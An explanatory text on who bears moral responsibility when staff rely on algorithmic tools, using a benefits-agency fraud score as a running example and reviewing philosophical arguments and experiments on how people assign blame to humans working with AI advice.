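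The explanation can also make the affected person look responsible. One popular kind of explanation describes what would have changed the result, such as "your score would have been below 70 if your wages had matched the tax record". This seems to put the result in the claimant's control, but she had reported her wages correctly and could not edit the tax authority's files. The designers choose which facts the explanation includes, so they can draw attention away from their own decisions, which would be a form of agency laundering.

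Lima and colleagues argue that whom the public blames matters even if courts can hold designers liable regardless, because public opinion influences regulation, and laws far from what people expect may meet resistance or slow the adoption of useful systems. Their argument is partly a prediction. They draw on studies in which people blamed algorithms or put too much trust in explanations, but they did not test whether adding an explanation shifts blame away from designers.

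They also do not want to abolish explanations. They recommend using models that people can understand directly, testing explanations with the people who will receive them, and recording human decisions from the first plan to the final audit. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that we should keep demanding explanations because what matters is whether people can explain the decision. He would avoid systems that leave humans merely checking outputs, but he accepts opaque systems in a supporting role if the people involved can still explain what they decided.

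This answers much of the worry about shifting blame, if the explanation covers the human choices as well as the score. The agency could tell the claimant in writing that the tax authority had recorded one month's wages twice, that the agency's own import code had not caught the error, and that its project team had set the cut-off at 70 knowing that most of the people flagged would be honest. She could then dispute each act with the office responsible for it.

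## Whether a tool designed by others reduces the decision-maker's responsibility

The claimant would learn from such a letter what the tax authority, the developer of the import code and the project team had contributed to her rent arrears. The letter would not settle how much the caseworker is to blame. The caseworker formally decided to investigate, but other people built the score, chose the cut-off and limited her to four minutes per file. Philosophers disagree about whether choices like these reduce her moral responsibility.

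### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) traces both conditions to Aristotle. Thompson's test for officials is a version of these conditions. As in that test, ignorance caused by negligence is no excuse, and neither is loss of control caused by recklessness.

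The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The caseworker knows that she is opening an investigation and that the agency will suspend payments. Philosophers disagree about how precisely she must foresee the consequences. Some would require her to believe that a claimant might fall behind with the rent, while others would require only that she believe someone might be harmed.

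A tool can weaken this knowledge. If the caseworker has heard only the supplier's test figure, she greatly underestimates how many flagged claims are honest. She may also not know that she is allowed to close a flagged claim. Her control is limited too, because she cannot change how the software calculates scores and never sees the claims that score below 70.

Habli and colleagues examine these problems in the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It analyses 48 items from a patient's record and recommends, for each four-hour period, doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. A doctor makes the final decision, and she meets both conditions for that choice. But she cannot alter how the software weighs the data, and she often cannot find out why it recommends a particular dose.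 Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record. The software may also recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

Habli and colleagues conclude that the doctor faces a dilemma: the tool adds little if she works out the treatment herself, but she has even less control and knowledge if she accepts its recommendation blindly.

Checking a recommendation can take less work than producing one, which sometimes makes the dilemma less severe. A doctor can refuse extra fluid for a visibly swollen patient without calculating the ideal dose. The caseworker can compare the wage record with a letter from the employer without reproducing the score. A tool can even make her more responsible. If the screen showed a warning that two wage entries looked identical, she would know more than she could have noticed on her own and have less excuse for going ahead.

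### Matthias's responsibility gap

Most machines cause little confusion about who is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, observes that people usually hold the operator responsible for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible for one that does not. The operating manual transfers control to the operator by describing how the machine will behave. This applies even to a candle, whose manual is unwritten. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

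Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down when machines keep learning after they leave the factory. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Engineers cannot remove all such errors, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control over what the machine did to take responsibility for it.

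Matthias defines the responsibility gap for machines that choose a course of action and carry it out without human intervention. The benefits agency's fraud score is only advisory. Matthias considers having an expert check each output and take responsibility for it, but rejects this because people build such machines for situations where no expert is available. The agency has a caseworker to check each score and take responsibility for it. The agency's software also stays the same between updates, so the supplier can test the version in use.

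*The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) uses a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that has a similar limit. He defines a gap as a case where something that can act but cannot be responsible does something that a normal human would have been responsible for, and no one else is fully responsible for it. A score that has no effect until a caseworker clicks does not fit this definition well.

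Requiring a person to approve decisions based on a score closes the accountability gap only if she can check the score. If she approves every flag without reading it, the agency is in effect letting the tool decide, even though her name is on the decisions.

### Zeiser's attributability gap

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, asks whose decision it was, while much of the debate about responsibility gaps is about whom to blame for errors. A decision is attributable to a person, in this sense, if it expresses her values, as a lenient judge's sentences express leniency. Zeiser argues that an advisory tool can prevent a decision from expressing the person's values even when the tool makes no mistakes.

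In Zeiser's main example, a recruiter called Susan must fill one job from many applications. She wants a diverse team, sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. To save time, she uses a tool that ranks the candidates. She cannot tell exactly how it weighs experience against education, or how a candidate's commitment to diversity affects the ranking. If she follows the ranking, her choice depends partly on values she has never considered.

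Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It occurs when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the decision and that the decision-maker has not endorsed as her own. It would not be enough for Susan to happen to share those values, because she has to know which values the tool presupposes before she can endorse them.

The problem is most obvious with tools that recommend an action. One system for breast cancer predicts which treatment other doctors would have chosen for a similar patient and recommends the most likely one. Those doctors' views about which side effects are acceptable influence the recommendation, although nobody has written them down.

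Zeiser argues that making a tool purely descriptive does not avoid this, because descriptions also depend on value judgements. Software that classifies a mole as possibly cancerous leaves the doctor and patient to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing, but somebody still has to decide what to measure, which data to collect and whether the results must meet some standard of fairness. A person's character also includes how carefully she establishes the facts before acting on them, and a tool takes over some of that work.

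The fraud score is descriptive, since 78 is an estimate and not an instruction. But the supplier's product manager counted honest overpayments as fraud, so a caseworker who thinks fraud requires dishonesty is unknowingly acting on a definition she would reject. The cut-off then turns the estimate into something close to a recommendation, which adds the project team's values to the supplier's.

Zeiser suggests showing users the values in a tool so that they can endorse or reject them, or letting users adjust the tool to match their own values. Adjustment could suit a doctor and patient choosing a treatment together. In a benefits agency it would cause trouble, because if each caseworker set her own cut-off, a claimant's chance of being investigated would depend on which caseworker handled the file. The Dutch official who thought that a student with a car could pay for his own education was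 expressing his own values, and the student would probably have preferred him to follow a rule.

Zeiser leaves open which decisions should be attributable to an individual in this way. For a public office, it may matter more whether somebody with authority over policy endorsed the values in the tool. If the director knew and accepted the supplier's definition of fraud, the resulting decisions express the agency's judgement, which the caseworker applies like any other rule. If nobody at the agency knew the definition, the decisions express the judgement of a product manager who had no authority to decide whom the state investigates.

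In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton disagrees that attributability is the main problem. Walton argues that a firm can still name the recruiter who used the tool, but that she has not made the evaluation she was supposed to make. The dispute is partly about what "attributable" means. Walton calls a decision attributable if it can be connected to a person, whereas Zeiser also requires it to express that person's values. On either account, the recruiter's name on the decision is not evidence that she exercised judgement.

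### The moral buffer

A tool can also make a decision feel less like one's own. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) uses the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that a computer interface can put between people and the consequences of their actions. Many of her examples are military. In one, the help feature of a tool for planning deadly missions is a cheerful cartoon dog.

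Cummings draws on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving another person painful electric shocks. When that person was close by, 70% of participants refused to continue, compared with 35% when the person was out of sight. The experiments did not involve decision tools, so they support her idea only by analogy.

Her hospital example is closer to the benefits agency. Hospitals use the APACHE system to estimate when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers recommend it only for consultation, but because its predictions are usually accurate, Cummings fears that overworked staff may come to treat them as the default and tell themselves that the computer decided to end life support. She distinguishes this moral buffer from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term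 for how people switch off their conscience to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer can make disengagement easier, but it can also affect people who have no wish to do wrong.

Feeling less responsible does not make anyone less responsible. If a doctor ends life support without thinking about the patient, her detachment is a reason to criticise her. A buffer reduces responsibility only if it also takes away control or knowledge, and philosophers disagree about when it does. Suppose the caseworker's screen shows a claim number and a score, but no name or reminder that payments will stop, and she clicks without thinking about the suspension rule, though she knows about it.

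Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that only conscious awareness counts towards blame, so the caseworker might have an excuse. Others think that knowledge she isn't thinking about at the time is enough, since a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems to be to blame. This second view is more plausible for the caseworker, because otherwise she could avoid blame by taking care never to think about claimants. The people who designed the screen may also be to blame for making the consequences easy to forget. How much tools change people's sense of responsibility is a question for experiments.

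### The responsibility vacuum

An organisation can produce decisions faster than its staff can understand them. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, study this problem in software companies where AI agents write code, automatic tests check it and a person approves each change. In their terms, someone has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises her as the one entitled to make it. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can understand the decision's inputs, how they led to it and how it might go wrong, well enough to take responsibility for it.

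A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision occurred and nobody had both. For a decision D and any person or body E:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) and, for every E, not (Authority(E, D) and Capacity(E, D))

Romanchuk and Bondar then compare two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, and H is the number a person can properly verify in that period. As long as G is no greater than H, she can understand what she approves. Once G exceeds H by a large enough factor, approval becomes a ritual in which she still signs but relies on quick signals, such as a message that the automatic tests passed.

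A proper review takes 20 minutes, so the agency's limit of four minutes per file rules one out at any cut-off. Suppose the agency drops the limit and gives one caseworker 150 hours a month to decide which flagged claims to investigate, while colleagues carry out the investigations. She can then complete 450 proper reviews a month.

| | Cut-off of 70 | Cut-off of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims per month (G) | 650 | 296 |
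| Proper reviews she can complete (H) | 450 | 450 |
| Hours needed to review every flag | About 217 | About 99 |
| Time per file if she spreads her 150 hours evenly | Just under 14 minutes | About 30 minutes |

At a cut-off of 80, the caseworker can review every file with about 51 hours left over, so she has no excuse for approving one unread. At 70, she would need about 67 more hours than she has. By choosing the cut-off, the project team also decided whether she could be responsible for every decision she signs, though it may have thought it was only deciding how much fraud to look for. Whoever controls staffing has similar power, because a second caseworker with the same hours would make proper review possible at 70.

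Even at 70, the caseworker has some choice. She can spend 14 minutes on every file and perhaps understand none of them well enough, or she can review 450 properly and leave 200 unread. If she may send those 200 back and tell her manager why, she has more control than Romanchuk and Bondar assume, and she is responsible for whether she uses it. If her manager insists on a decision for every flag, there is a responsibility vacuum for each of the 200.

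More automatic checks do not necessarily help. A green tick beside "income data verified" is quicker to read than the wage record, so a hurried caseworker will look at the tick instead. She may then stop reading wage records at all, and the log records the same approval whether or not she opened the file.

Romanchuk and Bondar derive their limit from assumptions rather than measurements. They do not say how far G must exceed H before review becomes a ritual, so the agency would have to test whether 14 minutes is enough. Their idea of capacity is also demanding. If the supplier keeps its method secret, the caseworker could spend a whole day on the file without learning how the wage record led to a score of 78. On a strict reading of the definition, there would then be a vacuum at every cut-off. That seems too strong, because she is deciding whether to investigate, and the file may give her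 good enough reasons to do so or not, whatever the score.

The definition also applies to each decision separately. Perhaps nobody had both authority and capacity for the decision to investigate this claimant, but the project team could have had both when it chose 70. So other people can be fully responsible for creating a vacuum.

According to Romanchuk and Bondar, an organisation in this position must choose between three options. It can make fewer decisions, as the agency would by raising the cut-off to 80. It can make one person responsible for the results of a whole batch, so that the director answers for all 650 flags. Or it can openly let the system decide and accept liability as an organisation. Under the last option, no individual is responsible for each decision, but this is more honest than collecting signatures from someone who had no time to read the files.

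### Thermometers and other instruments

People rarely design the instruments they use. Nobody thinks a nurse is less responsible for a patient's care because she did not design the thermometer. People also rely on scientific studies and on what colleagues tell them, and Zeiser concedes that they inevitably adopt some value judgements from these sources. If design by others were enough to reduce responsibility, hardly anybody would be fully responsible for anything.

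This is a good objection to blaming the designer for every decision that involves a tool. But the nurse knows what a thermometer measures and can check a strange reading with a second thermometer in a minute. The caseworker does not know that the software counts honest overpayments as fraud, and she can fully check a score only by investigating, which stops the claimant's payments.

Even the nurse has an excuse if a new thermometer reads two degrees too high and she has no reason to suspect it. Matthias would treat this case like the exploding candle and hold the manufacturer responsible. The user's responsibility depends on whether she can find out what the output means and when to distrust it. The fraud score would be more like a thermometer if the supplier explained what the score counts as fraud and the agency told its caseworkers how often flags are right.

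### Choosing to rely on a tool

Relying on a tool is a choice, and a person can be responsible for that choice even if she could not have detected a particular error. Philosophers call this kind of argument "tracing". A drunk driver may have no control over the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Munch and colleagues note that such arguments have led some philosophers to doubt that responsibility gaps exist.

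Tracing also applies to ignorance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fitness centre employee presses what he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and a woman standing on it falls and breaks her arm. His ignorance might not excuse him if he had thrown away the staff booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the switch. Similarly, ignorance might not excuse a caseworker who skipped a training session about duplicate wage records.

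But tracing works only if the earlier choice was hers and she was at fault in making it. If the agency ordered her to use the score and never offered training, responsibility traces back to the director who bought the score. Some philosophers go further and argue that the man at the fitness centre is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that doing so was wrong. If he did not know, we have to look for an even earlier choice, and this regress could excuse many people.

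Relying on a tool can also be reasonable. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) imagine a clinician who disagrees with a system's recommendation but follows it because, in her experience, the system has always been right. They ask whether it is fair to hold only her accountable when the patient is harmed. She chose to trust the system, but its record gave her a reason to. She should have to explain why she trusted that record over her own assessment. If her explanation is good, she deserves much less blame than a clinician who never looked at the patient.

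Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) argue in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* that clinicians remain responsible for using tools they cannot assess. In their account, a person is responsible for a consequence if she acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. A clinician may be unable to predict which recommendations will be wrong, but she knows some will be. The company that sells the tool knows this too, and it chose to influence clinical decisions, so Smith and colleagues hold it responsible as well. They think a warning to users does not remove all the company's responsibility.

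They also explain why the clinician's position is unfair. The company tells her to check the tool's recommendations, but also that the tool can spot things she cannot. She is at fault if she follows a wrong recommendation or overrides a correct one. She may not be free to avoid the tool either, because her hospital, insurer and patient may all expect her to use it.

Knowing in general that a tool makes mistakes is a weak basis for blame, because everybody knows this about every tool. Blame depends more on whether the decision-maker could have caught the particular kind of mistake. Smith and colleagues discuss a research model, never used in a hospital, that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. In the data, these patients had survived more often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of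 the model's rating would be to blame, since she should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. She would have a better excuse if the error concerned a pattern that no doctor could recognise.

### Sharing responsibility without shrinking it

A tool's designer can be responsible for an outcome without making the user less responsible. Kaiserman argues in *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) that people often mistakenly treat responsibility as a pie, with a fixed amount for each outcome that they must divide among everyone involved. In his view, how responsible a person is depends on facts about her, the outcome and the relationship between the two, not on how responsible anyone else is.

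In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) discusses a case that supports this. Two assassins shoot the same victim, and both bullets pierce his heart at the same moment. Neither assassin can escape responsibility by saying the victim would have died anyway, an excuse Thompson also rejects, or claim only half the responsibility for the murder.

Compensation is a fixed amount that can be divided between the supplier and the agency. If the claimant's arrears cost her £600, each pound the supplier pays reduces the agency's share by a pound. This may be why people speak of responsibility "moving" to the supplier when they are thinking about who pays the compensation.

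The supplier's fault therefore does not excuse the caseworker. But each assassin controlled his own shot and knew what he was doing, whereas a badly designed tool can leave the caseworker with less control and less knowledge. If it does, she is less responsible because of what she could not do or know, and the supplier's fault only explains why she had those limits. If she had noticed the duplicate wages and opened the investigation anyway, the supplier's fault would not excuse her.

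Medical writers sometimes make the opposite mistake and assign all the responsibility to the user. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a tool, because a tool has no capacity for ethical judgement. This is a good reason not to blame the software, but it does not show that the clinician is solely responsible, because the people who designed, sold and bought the software are also capable of ethical judgement.

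*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2025) argues that when designers and decision-makers divide responsibility, some problems are not clearly assigned to either side, and each believes the other is handling them. The supplier may have expected the agency to remove duplicate records before importing them, while the agency may have expected the software to detect them. Neither checked for duplicates, although either could have prevented the claimant's arrears by doing so.

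### Whether a responsibility gap can be good

Munch and colleagues argue that there is some reason to welcome responsibility gaps, although other reasons may outweigh it. They imagine a government that must choose between human officials and an AI system to decide applications for financial aid. Both would make about the same number and kinds of mistakes, and each mistake would deny somebody money they were owed. If officials decide, some of them will be responsible for wrongdoing, whereas Munch and colleagues assume that nobody will be fully responsible for the AI system's individual decisions.

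On one view, being responsible for wrongdoing makes a person's life go worse even if nobody ever finds out, apart from any blame, guilt or dismissal it brings. Suppose a parent learns that her daughter Anna and another person, Dora, are in hospital after a fight in which one attacked the other, who fought back in self-defence. The parent has reason to hope that Anna was not the attacker, even if nobody will ever learn the truth.

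The philosopher John Danaher had already argued that machines could spare people the psychological burden of tragic choices, where every option sacrifices something important. The argument from wrongdoing is broader because it also applies to ordinary decisions and to officials who feel no burden.

An obvious objection is that automation also deprives officials of the good of making right decisions. Munch and colleagues answer that avoiding wrong can matter more than doing right, and that automation can be better for officials even if the two matter equally. Suppose a right decision is worth 10 to the official and a wrong one −10, and officials decide rightly in four cases out of ten. The average value is then (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2 per decision, compared with zero when no human is responsible. They also respond to the charge that it is paternalistic to take away people's work for their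 own moral good, saying that this may be a reason against automation but does not cancel the reason for it.

A weakness of the argument is that many mistakes are not wrongdoing. An official who reads a file carefully and believes a false wage record has made a mistake but may not deserve blame. Automation would spare her some regret and perhaps an unfair reprimand. The argument is stronger when officials are careless or prejudiced, but then the agency could often retrain or replace them. Applicants also have an interest in somebody being responsible, since they may want an explanation and redress. Munch and colleagues accept that such interests can be important enough to make a responsibility gap undesirable overall.

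Their argument gives little support to tools that only advise. In their example, the official no longer takes part in the decision, whereas the caseworker does. Her name is on the record, so she can lose her job over an error she had no time to find. To protect her from that, the agency has to stop presenting the decision as hers and answer for it as an organisation.

### Reduced, divided or obscured

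Someone who says that a tool "takes away" responsibility may mean that it reduces one person's responsibility, divides responsibility among several people, or obscures who is responsible, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

A person is less responsible if the tool, or the way the organisation uses it, leaves her with less control or knowledge than she needs. The caseworker can argue this if she had four minutes and nothing on her screen showed the duplicate wages, but not if she had 20 minutes and the employer's letter was in the file.

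When a purchased tool is used, several people are almost always responsible for parts of the same result, but this division of responsibility excuses none of them. For example, the project team can be fully responsible for the cut-off while the caseworker is fully responsible for ignoring a letter.

Responsibility is obscured when other people cannot tell who is responsible. If the agency kept no record of who chose 70, the tribunal cannot tell whom to question, but the people who chose it are just as responsible. An organisation may hide its part deliberately or carelessly, as in agency laundering, or it may keep poor records.

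The remedies differ too. A second caseworker would give the staff time to review all 650 files, and a signed record of who chose the cut-off would show the tribunal whom to question, but neither measure would achieve both.

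## Experiments on how responsible people feel and whom others blame

Experiments can measure how responsible people in the caseworker's position feel, whom onlookers hold responsible, and whether people check a tool more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. These results can differ, since the caseworker might feel guilty about an investigation that nobody holds against her, yet read the next file no more carefully. Experiments cannot settle how much she is to blame for the claimant's rent arrears, because that depends on moral standards as well as facts.

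### Feeling responsible with fewer choices

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how limiting people's choices affects how responsible they feel. They analysed data from 274 people recruited online, who each oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second flights. In every flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one to choose from.

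In the first nine flights, the correct action was always among the remaining actions. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant experienced at least one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and with similar statements about the system and its developer.

People with a single action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less well. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Dividing the paper's test statistic (H = 98.87) by one less than the number of participants gives a rough effect size. By this measure, the groups account for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers, which is a large effect for a psychology experiment.

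The single-action group also decided more accurately and faster in the first nine flights. Their accuracy is unsurprising, since their only possible error was failing to take the one available action. More surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six. The software therefore made the drone safer only when it left people no choice, which was also when they felt least responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, and they warn against pseudo-choices that exist only to make somebody look responsible.

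The paper's abstract states that the responsibility participants assigned to the AI and its developer did not differ between groups. The results section also reports no difference for the developer, but it reports a significant one for the AI (H = 11.35), with a difference between the groups that had one and six actions. By the same rough measure, the effect on the AI's rating is about 4%, so the effect the abstract omits is small. Either way, people with one action felt much less responsible but did not shift a comparable amount of responsibility to anyone else.

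People who had several actions to choose from felt more responsible for the final crash than people who had fewer, although nobody could have prevented it. Their ratings depended on how much choice they seemed to have rather than how much control they had. The groups with more options had also crashed more often in earlier flights, so they may have seen the last crash as another mistake of theirs. A caseworker with two buttons on her screen could likewise feel responsible for every flag, even if her manager reopens every claim she closes.

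Most decision tools give advice without removing options. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites an earlier finding by the same group that people making ethical decisions felt they shared responsibility as much with an AI adviser as with a human one. It also cites a study in which experienced managers preferred advice from a person to advice from an algorithm when they wanted to share responsibility. Perhaps the managers expected others to blame them less if the adviser was human, however responsible they felt privately.

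People who say they accept responsibility may not act on it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally said they accepted responsibility while operating one, but the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay alert enough to take back control.

### Sharing a mistake with a machine or a colleague

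People may consider a human more responsible for a team's mistake when her teammate is an AI than when her teammate is another human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. Participants read about a person who processed bank loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not say which member had made it.

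Participants rated the human's responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human and less for the partner. Some imagined themselves in the team and others judged a stranger. The table gives the average ratings and the effect size d, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| Whom participants rated | The team's mistake | AI partner | Human partner | d |
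|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves (302 people) | Discriminating between applicants | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Themselves (296 people) | Lending more than clients could repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Themselves (part of a group of 601) | Discriminating between applicants | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| A stranger (the rest of the 601) | Discriminating between applicants | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| A stranger (part of a group of 602) | Falsifying clients' financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
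| A stranger (the rest of the 602) | Assigning wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |

In every comparison, people rated the human as more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. The severity of the mistake made no significant difference, although the wrong file numbers only caused another team to work overtime. People rated themselves about nine points less responsible than they rated a stranger, but they still took more responsibility with an AI partner than with a colleague.

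Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose. In the experiment with 602 people, participants rated the human as much more autonomous than the AI, and in a statistical analysis this difference accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but that did not explain their responsibility ratings. The evidence for the autonomy explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main effect, because Nyilasy and colleagues did not vary how much freedom the AI had, and participants rated autonomy only after they had assigned responsibility. The experiments were also not preregistered, meaning that the researchers did not publish their planned analysis before collecting data.

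The slider also treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided, an assumption Kaiserman calls the pie fallacy. Suppose a participant thinks she is just as responsible when her partner is software as when it is a person, but that software cannot take half the blame. She cannot express this with the slider and has to move it towards herself. Faas and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about each party separately.

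A tool lowered felt responsibility in one paper and raised it in the other, but the two papers made different comparisons. Faas and colleagues compared people who had more choices with people who had fewer, all using the same software. Nyilasy and colleagues compared working with an AI partner to working with a human one. Nobody in their study worked alone, so their results don't show that adding an AI to a job makes a person feel more responsible than before. Both results fit the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to choose. The drone software limited the human's choices, whereas in the bank the AI seemed to be the one with limited choices.

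On that reading, a caseworker who opens a wrongful investigation because of a score may take more of the blame than one who acted on a colleague's tip. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although the bank stories did not specify who had control. They also included no option to blame the company that built the AI.

### Punishing people who followed advice

Calling somebody responsible costs nothing, so Leib and colleagues also measured how much people would pay to punish that person. They first asked 60 people to choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 points and giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some of them had read advice, written by either GPT-4 or a person, to make the selfish or the generous choice.

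Then 633 evaluators, a representative American sample, judged these choices. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point the evaluator spent. Evaluators knew whether the advice came from an AI or a human and what it recommended, but they did not read the advice itself. The researchers paid out some of the decisions in real money.

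| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a human | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a human | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice reduced the punishment by about 20%, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about 13%. Whether the adviser was human made no significant difference. This null result was fairly precise, since for people who had followed selfish advice, the 95% confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than about a third of a point between human and non-human advisers.

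Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible). When a decision-maker had followed selfish advice, evaluators gave a human adviser 37.8 and an AI adviser 35.7. The difference was statistically significant but less than a tenth of a standard deviation. By comparison, a human adviser's share fell by about 22 points when the decision-maker ignored the advice. Leib and colleagues describe this part of the study as exploratory.

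People held a decision-maker slightly more responsible for following an AI than for following a human, but did not punish her more. Leib and colleagues suggest that evaluators may not have wanted to pay for extra punishment, or that the slider, unlike the punishment task, made them think about the adviser. They also suggest the simplest explanation, that the gap in responsibility may have been too small to affect punishment. Nyilasy and colleagues found the same kind of gap, but it was much smaller here, probably because everyone knew who had made the choice.

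### Mock juries and doctors who overrule an AI

Researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors and judge a doctor who disagreed with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that 1,334 American adults took part and answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

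In every version of the first story, a radiologist missed a patient's bleed. When the story mentioned no AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, which was not a significant change. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, 73% did. In a second story, about a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the cancer, compared with about 65% when no AI was involved or the AI had missed it too.

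Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty", but the experiment had no version in which a human colleague had spotted the bleed. Evaluators in Leib and colleagues' study punished people more for ignoring good advice, whether or not it came from a machine. The penalty may therefore apply to ignoring any correct warning.

Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes helped the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants that only 1% of the scans the AI passed as normal were abnormal reduced the share siding with the patient from 50% to 34%. Bernstein thinks such figures remind people that AI is not perfect. Participants may also have taken the low error rate to mean that this scan was unusually hard to read. Learning that half of the AI's alarms were false made other participants more sympathetic to a radiologist who had overruled the AI.

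The order of work also affects blame. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who again missed a bleed that the AI had found. 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's finding already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The agency could copy this by having the caseworker record her view of a file before the score appears. But the experiment shows only that jurors see two readings as more careful. It doesn't show that a second reading catches more bleeds.

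Legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following an AI that departs from standard care. A larger study, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), repeated an earlier American experiment on this question and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether another careful doctor could have made the same decision.

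| What the doctor did | US public (1,202 people) | German public (1,358 people) | German physicians (248 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected a standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected a non-standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

When the AI recommended a standard dose, all three groups rated a doctor who rejected it as less reasonable than one who accepted it, by 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. Rejecting it meant going against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who accepted it and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings equivalent, but their test ruled out only differences of half a standard deviation or more. A smaller difference could still affect a close case.

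They also conclude that all three groups weighed both the AI's advice and standard care. The American public's answers fit that conclusion well. But the German physicians rated accepting the advice highly whichever dose the AI had recommended, and the statistical test did not show that standard care changed the effect of accepting or rejecting it. A simpler rule of following the AI fits their answers about as well.

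In these studies, people tend to blame someone more for wrongly overruling an AI than for wrongly agreeing with it. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, so patients have to undergo unnecessary follow-up tests.

The caseworker has a similar incentive. If she closes a claim with a score of 78 and it turns out to be fraudulent, the log will show that the software flagged it. If she investigates and finds nothing, her result is the same as her colleagues get from three flags out of four. Investigating is therefore safer for her, even though it stops an honest claimant's payments. Bernstein's results suggest that showing the share of mistaken flags to any manager who reviews a claim she closed would partly remedy this.

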